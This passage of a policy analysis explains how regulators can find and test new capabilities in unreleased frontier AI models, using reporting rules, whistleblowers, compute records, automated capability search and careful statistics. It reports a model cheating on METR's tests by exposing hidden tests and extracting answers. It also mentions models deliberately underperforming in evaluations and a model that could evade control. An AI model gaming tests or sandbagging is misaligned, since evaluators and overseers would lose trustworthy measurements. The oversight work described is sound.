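| An insider misuses the model | Help it gives compared with public models; biological, chemical and cyber test scores; resistance to prompts that get round its safeguards | Staff vetting; records of security violations | Who has access; logging; defences against people who try to manipulate staff |

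The comparison with public models is the most useful entry for finding new capabilities because it comes closest to the novelty test. But IAPS would put the evidence on insiders in a confidential annex, since details of a company's defences could help a malicious employee. Someone who reads only the public summary could therefore miss a new capability, so a regulator should always ask for the annex.

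IAPS would cover an internal system if it posed more risk than anything the same company had released. It might pose more risk because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out. The company would update its report within 14 days if the risk from means, motive or opportunity had risen, or after a serious and unforeseen incident. It would also report every quarter to catch small changes that add up.

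This would get the substation model's ability reported much sooner. Its developer discovered the ability on 3 March, and the finding clearly increases the model's means of causing harm, so an update would be due by 17 March, 76 days before the quarterly summary that California might receive on 1 June. In the Medicare case, a regulator would have heard by 26 August, about two weeks before Services Australia did.

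The company still writes the report, so it can leave things out. IAPS would require it to explain any missing category of evidence and to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusions. Without an explanation, a regulator can't tell whether the company hid a result or never ran the test. The regulator can also check the explanation against other evidence. If a company says it skipped cyber tests because its model is weak at programming, but its engineers use that model for most of their code, the regulator can question that explanation.

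Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, concentrates on developers' use of internal models to automate their own research. Its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would require developers to tell the federal government confidentially, every quarter, how far they have automated this work. The group wants these reports to use measures that an auditor can check, and would give companies four business days to report a material change. DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (26 October 2026) described the framework as a way to give Washington a closer look at AI's role in developing new models.

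Such reports could reveal a new capability directly. IAPS suggests measuring the share of a company's real software tasks that a model can complete, and how much computing power goes to experiments designed and coded by AI models rather than people. If the internal model completes 65% of the software tasks and the best public system completes 30% under the same conditions, the company has a model that is much better at this work than any public system. It may also develop its next model faster, so the regulator should expect other new abilities sooner.

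However, figures on automated research wouldn't reveal a new ability to design toxins, and would reveal the substation ability only by chance. Some of these figures can also change for unrelated reasons. For example, IAPS suggests comparing spending on models used for research with researchers' salaries, but that ratio would rise if the company laid off some researchers. This kind of report is useful alongside one on dangerous capabilities but doesn't remove the need for it.

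### Staff, computing records and outside evaluators

Employees can reveal a finding that their company has not reported. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the technical staff who work directly with a model will usually be the first to know about a new risk. They can also give a regulator the name of a test or the date of a meeting, which makes it much harder for the company to answer vaguely. But an employee may have seen only one result, or misunderstood it, so the regulator should use the disclosure to request the underlying records.

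Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025) lists whistleblower protection among the law's main parts. But an engineer who discovers a new capability by chance might not qualify, because the law covers only staff who work on risk. An employee who knows only that a well-guarded model has an alarming new capability may also struggle to show the specific and substantial danger that the law requires.

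Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a lower standard for a hypothetical government project to build very advanced AI. She would consider protecting staff who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. She would also let technical staff raise safety concerns anonymously through a representative, in a process that has to resolve the concerns rather than just record them. Legislators could adapt both ideas for private companies. The lower standard would probably lead to more mistaken reports, which seems acceptable if the reports go confidentially to a regulator with people who can check them.

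Computing records are useful because the company doesn't write all of them. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and a data centre has records of its electricity use. Larkfield, for example, declared 1 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, although its cluster could perform about 8.3 × 10^25 in the same 60 days. Larkfield's account would be more credible if records showed that most of the chips served customers during that time, but if nearly all of them worked on one job throughout, that would suggest it had understated the training.

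A regulator may need to add up the computation shown in several records. *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, from the California Department of Technology, quotes the state's definition of a frontier model, which counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A company that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and used another 2 × 10^25 to improve it would have crossed the threshold of 10^26. If it rented chips from a different provider for each job, neither provider could see the total.

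Even perfect records would show only how much computation the chips did, not whether a model learned chemistry or how to hold a conversation. They may also miss an ability that came from better software around an old model. Partly for that reason, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) proposes that the government select developers for review, rather than individual models. Computing records are therefore best for finding undeclared training runs, which the regulator can then ask about.

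Outside evaluators can test the model itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *Başlıca şirketler ABD'ye yapay zeka modelleri için test erişimi sağlayacak* in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet. Developers often give the center versions with reduced safeguards or none, which helps because a model's refusal can hide an ability. But evaluators see only the models that companies submit.

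Evaluators who work inside a company and have continuing access could also see models between those submissions. They might notice that engineers had started using an unfamiliar model, or that a test result had led to a sudden meeting. To be useful to a regulator, they need access to every internal model above an agreed level, permission to run tests of their own choosing, and a contract that lets them report what they find without the company's approval.

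The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, defines an outside verifier's assessment as a review of a developer's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation. A verifier could conclude that the monitoring is adequate without testing the newest model itself. Requiring verifiers to test a sample of internal models would make them more likely to find a new capability.

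### What companies publish, and the model OpenAI paused

Companies' own papers and system cards (the documents describing a model's abilities and tests) are easy to obtain, but they usually come out too late to alert a regulator to the model they describe. IAPS worked out from Anthropic's publications that an early version of Mythos Preview was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, 42 days before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 revealed about six months of internal use and safety testing before release. These dates help a regulator estimate how long companies use new models internally before releasing them. A company may not publish a system card at all for a model it never releases.

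In an unusually informative account, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), OpenAI said it had let some staff use a model trained to work on long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and the company paused access. It then built new tests, trained the model to behave better over long tasks, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control. OpenAI had already restored limited access by the time it told the public.

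The pause was sensible, and publishing the lessons helped other developers. But outsiders who relied on the post learned of the problem only after OpenAI had chosen a remedy and decided the model was fit to use again. Under the IAPS proposal, OpenAI would probably have had to submit an updated report within 14 days, while a regulator could still ask whether the new tests were good enough.

An attentive regulator might have asked earlier anyway. OpenAI says at the start of the post that it had announced an achievement by an internal general-purpose model about two months before. Companies like to announce such achievements, and each announcement shows that the company has a model the public can't use. The regulator can respond with a short letter asking who uses the model, what it can do that public systems can't, and whether the company has restricted it since.

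### Searching for what nobody has noticed

None of these sources can reveal an ability that nobody has seen. Ordinary tests are of limited help because they cover only abilities and situations that somebody thought of. If a behaviour appears in one situation in a thousand, a hundred randomly chosen tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. A model may also perform below its ability in tests.

Expert probing is less rigid. Specialists spend days or weeks with a model, following up surprises and changing their questions as they learn. A virologist might notice that a model had corrected a subtle mistake in a laboratory method, and then test how far that skill went. *Is the new ChatGPT agent really a weapons risk?*, published by Information Age, reports that when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in 2025, it said testers had found "some qualitatively new capabilities" that would be particularly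 useful to a malicious actor. That warning is useful, but it isn't a finding of novelty until someone names the public systems used for comparison.

Experts are scarce, though, and tend to look in their own fields. A team of virologists and hackers could miss a new skill in manipulating financial markets. Outside testers may also have little time. IAPS notes that they had three weeks with GPT-5 before its release. A regulator could make it more likely that testers find unexpected skills by reserving some testing time for people from unrelated fields, with no list of questions to complete.

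Reviewers can also look for new capabilities in transcripts, the records of what a model did and wrote in work it has already done. OpenAI found the Medicare breach this way. Reviewers can search for surprising outcomes, such as an agent reaching a computer it had no password for or completing a task all earlier models had failed. They don't need to know what skill produced the outcome.

The difficulty is the number of transcripts. If an automatic filter wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 10,000, a billion transcripts would produce about 100,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each, one person would need about eight years to read them. A company therefore has to rank the alarms and review them continuously, rather than wait for an incident like the Hugging Face attack to prompt a search. Transcripts also show only what people asked the model to do and what it did along the way, so they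 contain no evidence of abilities it hasn't used.

After a model is released, many more people try many more things with it. CFG quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people to discover some of what it can do. If an ability shows up in one conversation in 100,000, testers who hold 1,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it, but over a million conversations it would appear ten times on average.

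Monitoring after release is therefore an effective way to find new capabilities, but by then they are available to everyone who uses the model. A developer can get some of the same benefit before wide release by releasing the model in stages, first to its own staff and then to a few thousand customers, and reading the transcripts before each expansion. This doesn't work for open-weight models, because the developer can't see what people do with copies on their own computers.

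### Using one model to search another

Automated capability discovery tries to reproduce some of this exploration before release. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, use one model, which they call the scientist, to invent tasks for another, the subject. The same model can play both parts. The search works as follows:

1. The researchers start an archive with a few trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting.
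2. The scientist reads a random sample from the archive and invents a new family of tasks. It writes code containing specific examples, instructions for the subject and a way to score the answers.
3. The scientist checks its work for errors and sees how easily the subject solves the tasks, then adjusts the difficulty.
4. A separate program finds the most similar tasks in the archive. The scientist compares them with its proposal and discards the proposal unless it is "interestingly new".
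5. The subject attempts the remaining tasks several times, reasoning step by step. A program scores answers that are plainly right or wrong, and a model acts as judge for the rest.
6. The results go into the archive. Tasks that the subject consistently solves count as discovered capabilities, and those it consistently fails count as failures.
7. The search returns to the second step, with a larger archive to build on.

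Afterwards, the scientist sorts the tasks into groups, picks out surprising successes and failures, and writes a report.

Lu and colleagues first used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in both roles. After 5,000 rounds, the archive held 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, including puzzles, programming and legal interpretation. The model solved a 17-clue logic riddle that the researchers couldn't find online, but failed to carry out three simple arithmetic operations in order. The search cost about 10 cents for each task created, so the total would be about $500 even if every discarded proposal cost the same amount.

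The researchers then asked human reviewers to check the results. The reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and mostly agreed with the automatic scores. But those scores were slightly too high, and agreement fell on the tasks that reviewers rated very difficult. This lower agreement is a serious weakness for a regulator because a dangerous new capability is likely to involve difficult tasks, so experts would have to read those answers themselves.

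The choice of scientist also changed what the search found. When Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model, invented tasks for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 new ones in 46 groups, more than twice as many as GPT-4o had. Its tasks were often stranger. One was to design a language for an underwater species that navigates by echoes. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientists. Even after 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o as scientist, about a fifth of its proposals were still new, so the search was far from complete.

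The method has not yet been shown to find the abilities regulators worry about most. Its experiments used text tasks with a single exchange, but a model would need tools and many steps to break into a network. Lu and colleagues hope to extend the method to such tasks, and they recommend it as an addition to existing safety tests. A scientist model may also miss dangerous tasks or refuse to propose them. Using the unreleased model as one of the scientists might produce tasks that older models would miss.

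The search counts a task as new if it differs from others in the archive, whereas a regulator wants to know whether any public system can do it. Lu and colleagues largely show how to check this, because they also ran all 1,330 of GPT-4o's tasks on Llama 3 8B, a weaker open-weight model, with the same instructions and scoring. GPT-4o succeeded at almost all the tasks that Llama 3 8B did.

A regulator could have a developer do the same with every system in the comparison set. Running 1,330 tasks five times on each of five public systems takes 33,250 attempts, which would cost about $1,660 at five cents each. Tasks that the unreleased model usually completes and every public system usually fails would go to experts for a proper test. More realistic tasks with tools could easily cost a hundred times as much, but a company training frontier models could still afford that.

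The search needs repeating as the model changes. Companies' safety frameworks call for new evaluations after a given increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing. Hastings-Woodhouse compared these thresholds as of September 2025 and found a twofold increase for OpenAI, fourfold for Anthropic and sixfold for Google DeepMind. If effective compute grew sixteenfold, OpenAI would need to run four rounds of evaluation, Anthropic two and Google DeepMind one. Developers should search for unknown abilities at the shortest of these intervals, each time effective compute doubles. They should also search whenever they give a model a major new tool, since that can add an ability without any training.

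## Testing a claim that a model can do something new

An automated search, an employee or a company announcement may suggest that a model has a new capability, but somebody still has to test the claim. The five-step comparison with public systems covers part of the work, and a full test has eight steps:

1. Turn the claim into a task with a pass mark.
2. Choose problems that no model could have seen during training.
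3. Give every system the same budget, the same harness (the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions) and equal effort at elicitation.
4. Fix the number of attempts.
5. Record any human help.
6. Read the transcripts and check the answers.
7. Have outsiders repeat the test.
8. Report "confirmed", "not confirmed" or "cannot tell".

### The task and the problems

A claim that a model can do something new can cover more than one ability. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability to find software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses finding flaws and exploiting them separately, and reaches a different conclusion about each.

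To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen sets of cyber tests into one index. Mythos Preview's score on it was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so the organisations may have searched harder. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

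The task should also name the exact version of the model. Some people concluded from results for an early version of Mythos Preview that it was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

If a task has several stages, a failure at one stage can hide an ability at another. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office computers, so the result gives little information about its skill with industrial equipment. To test the claim about substation controllers, a tester should run the whole attack as well as some attempts that start at the controllers.

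The problems have to be new to the model, or it may be repeating an answer from its training data. One way to ensure this is to use problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and importance. The models worked without internet access but had an offline library of mathematics papers.

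Such problems don't stay unseen for long. According to the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Epoch can still compare later models fairly by leaving out any problem solved before a model's training data ends.

Testers can also use problems that somebody has solved but not published, so they know a solution exists. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes a project called First Proof, in which mathematicians contribute such problems from their own research. For cyber skills, a regulator could commission new simulated networks and keep them private.

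### The same harness and budget

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. A model's score depends on how efficiently it solves the games compared with human players. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran the model in two harnesses. The scores below come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

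| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarise long conversations. The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. Astra scored 34 points higher with no extra reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

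On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. That 55-point lead is very large, but many reports made it look like 92 points by comparing Sol's score with the 99.9% Astra scored on a different harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by TNW, points out the mismatch and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison.

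Sol also improves with a better harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company let Sol keep its reasoning and summarise long conversations. The developer reported this figure itself and used a different set of games, so it shouldn't be compared directly with Astra's 99.9% either.

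A tester should compare the models in a shared harness, to see how they differ under identical conditions, and in harnesses adapted to each model, to see what a determined user could get from them. The second comparison matters more for judging novelty, because a public system that succeeds in a better harness already has the capability. To keep that comparison fair, the tester could spend the same number of engineering days adapting the harness to each model.

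Testers can easily put less effort into the comparison systems than into the new model. AISI acknowledged in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it hadn't looked for ways to improve the performance of the two open-weight models it tested on its cyber tasks. It thinks the results slightly understate what those models can do. In a test of whether a capability is new, the same omission would make the new model look further ahead than it is.

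A public system may also fail because it refuses or deliberately underperforms. The Frontier Model Forum's good practices include ruling out both explanations and prompting every model in the same way. Testers can also usefully give each system an easier version of the task that it should pass. If a system fails that too, the test may be faulty.

The number of tokens a model is allowed to use can also change the result. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of up to 12 leading models on seven sets of tasks, with token budgets mostly 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. On several sets, including cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, scores kept rising well past the usual budgets. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a small budget can hide much of the difference between an old model and a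 new one.

In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest cyber tasks on every attempt with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. It also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing models at the same budgets, from low to high, and publishing the whole curve of performance against budget. The low-budget results matter too, because they show what people with little money could do.

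### The number of attempts

In Epoch's official run of the Erdős test, each of five models had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems and the other four models solved none. Epoch made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Counting every attempt, Astra solved 5 problems.

Both numbers are true, but a company that announced only the five solved problems would give a misleading impression. The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. All the attempts together, including 172 failed attempts at 56 other problems, cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solved problem. Epoch AI published all this and kept the official score at 3%.

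Adamczewski and Bloom summarise a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that AI companies announce their successes without listing the problems their models failed to solve. Without that list, a regulator can't calculate the success rate. Even a fairly weak model will eventually succeed if a tester can keep trying until something works. A regulator should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and ask for the result of every one.

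Even a careful tester can get the budget wrong. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when Epoch ran the test, so Epoch used Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Astra's failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. Epoch later recalculated the costs and removed a third solution, which had cost $405. The correction was imperfect because the model had been told it had more money left than it did, which may have affected how it paced its work.

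Two solved problems are also weak evidence that Astra is better than any one of the other models. If Astra and Sol were equally good and had two successes between them, both would be Astra's about a quarter of the time by chance.

Repeated attempts give stronger evidence than a single one. Astra solved one of the two problems in 6 of 6 attempts and the other in 4 of 4, but Epoch reported only one attempt by Sol at each. For at most $1,500, a tester could give Sol five more attempts at one of these problems. If Sol failed all five and Astra succeeded in five new attempts under the same limits, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because two equally good models would produce a split that favourable to Astra only once in 252 times.

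Testers need to take the same care after an automated search. If a tester compares two equally good models on 1,330 tasks and accepts a 5% chance of error on each, about 66 tasks could wrongly appear to show a difference. The tester should run new attempts on each task that appears to show a difference, and judge it only on the new results.

### What ten attempts can establish

AISI's network attack test, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

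Mythos Preview finished in 3 of its 10 attempts. This gives an estimated success rate of 30%, but with so few attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A regulator therefore can't tell from this result whether the model would succeed more often than it fails.

AISI called Mythos Preview the first model to finish the test, and it had also run Opus 4.6 ten times with the same budget. It seems safe to assume that Opus 4.6 finished in 0 of 10. To compare the two, imagine that the models were equally good and that three of the 20 attempts were bound to succeed. The chance that all three belonged to Mythos Preview is:

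(10 × 9 × 8) / (20 × 19 × 18) = 0.105

A one-sided exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.11. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they rule out luck, so the completed attacks alone don't establish that Mythos Preview was better. A fourth success would have lowered the *p*-value to 0.04.

The number of steps completed provides more evidence. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A tester who had the number for every attempt could also compare individual attempts, including the partial progress that a count of completed attacks leaves out.

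AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the task in 6 of 10 attempts. The same calculation, comparing this result with 0 of 10, gives a *p*-value of about 0.005, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference. It is much less clear that the newer version was better at this task than the earlier one, because comparing six successes with three gives a *p*-value of about 0.18.

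More attempts would have made the first result stronger evidence. If each model had made 20 attempts with the same success rates, the score would have been 6 against 0 and the *p*-value about 0.01. The tester has to choose 20 at the start, because someone who runs ten, dislikes the result and runs ten more has an extra chance of getting a low *p*-value by luck.

All ten attempts used the same network, so they show how reliably a model can attack that network but are much weaker evidence about others. The network also had no defenders, and a model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI said it couldn't be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Ten attempts on each of several networks would be better evidence of a general capability than a hundred attempts on one network.

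### Why absence is harder to show

As with tests for lying, a few failures are much weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than one success is that it has it. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. This matters for novelty because the tester has to show both that the new model has the capability and that the public systems lack it.

To say with 95% confidence that a system's success rate is below 5%, a tester needs 59 independent attempts that all fail. A system that succeeds 5% of the time would fail 58 attempts in a row with probability 0.95^58, or 0.051, and 59 in a row with probability 0.95^59, or 0.048, which is below the 0.05 limit. The table shows the number of straight failures needed for other rates, and the cost at $85 an attempt.

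| To show that the success rate is below | Straight failures needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | $425 |
| 30% | 9 | $765 |
| 10% | 29 | $2,465 |
| 5% | 59 | $5,015 |
| 1% | 299 | $25,415 |

If the public system succeeds once, 59 attempts are no longer enough, and the tester needs 93 in total to put the system's success rate below 5%. Running 59 attempts on each of five comparison systems would cost about $25,000, which a frontier developer can easily afford. The same number of attempts would not be feasible for a biology task that takes a month in a laboratory.

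Even 59 failures are informative only if the test gives the system a fair chance. A model that refuses every time, or runs out of tokens just before the last step, will fail all 59 times for that same reason. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models on AISI's two simulated attacks, found that performance kept rising with the computing budget, with no observed plateau. Testers who report that a model lacks a capability should therefore always state the largest computing budget they tried.

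### Help from people, and help to people

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

Claude might have seen something the researchers had missed, or it might have restated what they already suspected. On those facts alone, a tester would have to answer "cannot tell" when asked whether Claude can make such discoveries by itself.

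In a controlled test, testers would find a similar problem with unpublished results and try it on the new model and the best public model, each with and without the researchers' notes. If only the new model succeeds without the notes, it has a capability that the public model lacks. If both succeed with the notes and neither does without them, the researchers deserve most of the credit. If only the new model succeeds with the notes, and neither does without them, it has a narrower new capability as a research assistant.

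The tester should log every prompt, hint and correction, any feedback the model received on its answers, and each time a person chose the best of several answers. McFadyen and colleagues ran their main tests twice, once telling the models whether each answer was correct and once only acknowledging it, and the feedback made a considerable difference on some tasks. Whether to allow such feedback depends on the harm being considered. An attacker usually finds out at once whether an exploit works, but someone following a model's laboratory instructions may not know for weeks.

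Testing how much a model helps people requires an uplift study. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory work either with AI models or with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

Those percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76. Nine successes in total are too few to show that AI didn't help. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. A very large benefit, such as an increase from 6.6% to 30%, is therefore unlikely, but the trial doesn't rule out that AI doubled the success rate.

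A trial would need about 640 people, more than four times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. It is cheaper to record how far each person gets, which helps because many more people complete some of the steps than all of them. Easier tasks also produce more successes, though they may be less informative about the danger.

The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it can't show that newer ones are harmless. It compared AI with the internet, which is the right comparison for deciding whether AI adds any risk, but not for testing whether a model can do something new.

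### Checking how the model succeeded

An automatic score can be wrong if a model cheats on the test. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual harness. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

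METR calculated the result in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest, even though all three come from the same model and the same attempts. METR considered none of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method and the most sensible default, since the model didn't do the task. But it can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to complete the task honestly.

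Before the test, the tester should decide how to score attempts in which the model cheats. If the choice changes the result, the tester should publish both versions. People also need to read the transcripts, because a filter can't recognise every new way to cheat. They should start with the successes that would change the verdict if they turned out to be cheating. If a model breaks into the scoring system, the tester should record this separately, because it may be evidence of a cyber capability that the test wasn't designed to measure.

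A test result is more reliable if the model cannot interfere with the scoring. In the Erdős test, the model writes its proof in one isolated environment and a separate program checks it in another. The program confirms that the proof establishes the original statement without changing a definition or assuming the answer.

When a model's proofs are written in the programming language Lean, a computer can test them by checking each step. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs but others didn't, and OpenAI said the unchecked results could contain errors, as TNW reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. The release included solutions to many of Epoch's 68 problems.

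A regulator shouldn't give all 722 manuscripts the same weight. A manuscript with a Lean proof mostly needs a check that the Lean statement matches the problem mathematicians care about. The others need expert readers, which takes a lot of work. First Proof used 30 referees to review 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each.

A regulator can judge the collection from a random sample of the unchecked manuscripts. If it picked 59 and competent referees found no serious error in any of them, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the unchecked manuscripts contained a serious error. Choosing at random matters because a company would naturally offer its best work.

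Requiring a machine-checked proof can hide an ability, because a model might find the right argument but use up its budget translating it into a form a machine can check. An OpenAI model's answer to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a mixed approach for another set of unsolved problems, in which a program checks the answer and a mathematician confirms it before Epoch counts it in its headline results.

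A correct proof also shows only that the result is true. To claim that the model can solve such problems at a given rate and cost, OpenAI would have to say how many problems the model attempted, what help it had, and how much the attempts cost. The regulator could then give the same problems to the best public systems, as long as it excluded any system trained after the manuscripts came out.

### Repeating the test and reporting the result

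Outsiders should repeat the test using the same version of the model but fresh problems, because reusing the developer's problems may only repeat the developer's mistakes. They need the harness, the budget and the full list of attempts from the original test. Epoch has published the code and problems for its Erdős test, so anyone with a few hundred dollars can check a single result. Cyber and biology tests may have to stay confidential, but a second approved laboratory can still run them.

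Outside testers also need to be free to publish unwelcome results. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on private information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR also relied partly on test scores from OpenAI when it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

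The three possible verdicts are:

- Confirmed: the new model meets the pass mark, every system in the comparison set falls short of it, and luck, cheating or human help is not a likely explanation.
- Not confirmed: there is good evidence that the new model falls short, or that a public system also meets the mark.
- Cannot tell: the evidence is too weak for either conclusion.

The table applies them to AISI's network attack test, with Opus 4.6 as the only comparison system and a 5% chance of error for each model.

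| Result | Pass mark 5% | Pass mark 30% | Pass mark 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview 3 of 10, Opus 4.6 0 of 10 | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Newer Mythos Preview 6 of 10, Opus 4.6 0 of 10 | Cannot tell | Confirmed | Cannot tell |

At the 5% mark, both versions of Mythos Preview pass, but ten failures are too few to show that Opus 4.6 falls short. Ten failures are enough at the 30% mark, because a model with that success rate would fail ten times in a row only 3% of the time. The newer Mythos Preview's six successes are also just enough to put it above 30%. At the 50% mark, Opus 4.6 clearly falls short, but a model that succeeds less than half the time could easily get six successes in ten.

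The only "confirmed" verdict changes to "cannot tell" if the comparison set includes GPT-5.5. That model finished the same test in 3 of 10 attempts, so its true success rate could be above 30%.

Anyone who reports a verdict of "cannot tell" should state what evidence is missing. If the true success rates are 60% for the newer Mythos Preview and 30% for GPT-5.5, about 40 attempts with each model would have an 80% chance of showing that Mythos Preview is better. At $85 an attempt, that would cost about $6,800. Showing that GPT-5.5 falls below a 30% pass mark would take a different test, because no number of attempts can reliably show that a model falls below a pass mark equal to its true success rate.

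## Whom to tell about a new capability and what to do next

A test result can help protect people only if it reaches someone who can act on it. For the substation model, that means the power companies and the makers of their controllers, and an AI developer may have no contacts at either. Two proposals from 2024 describe how such a finding should be reported. In one, a central office passes it to the people who can defend against the capability. In the other, developers report to government and to one another.

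### Coordinated disclosure

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* adapts a practice from cybersecurity, in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. O'Brien and colleagues, who interviewed 66 experts, describe three roles. Finders discover a capability, a coordinator collects and sorts their reports, and defenders respond. A report would travel like this:

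1. A finder sees evidence of a dangerous dual-use capability. Finders include developers, outside evaluators, government testers and independent researchers.
2. The developer reports it to the coordinator by a legal deadline. Other finders tell both the developer and the coordinator.
3. The coordinator checks what kind of capability it is and sends serious reports to a working group for that danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.
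4. The agency that leads the group verifies the finding and brings in others who can help, including private companies.
5. The defenders and the developer act on it. If hundreds or thousands of people could die, the President and the National Security Council take over coordination.

Someone other than the developer may discover a new capability. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, academics test a biological design tool before release and get it to design viable viruses. They tell the developer, which has to tell the coordinator. If the developer doesn't report it, the academics can tell the coordinator themselves.

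It makes sense for a single office to receive reports, because few people who discover a new capability would know which agency to call. Specialised agencies would still handle the defence, since people who understand power grids rarely understand viruses. Some dangers, such as a model that can copy itself and evade control, don't clearly belong to any agency, so the office would handle those until a better-suited body took over.

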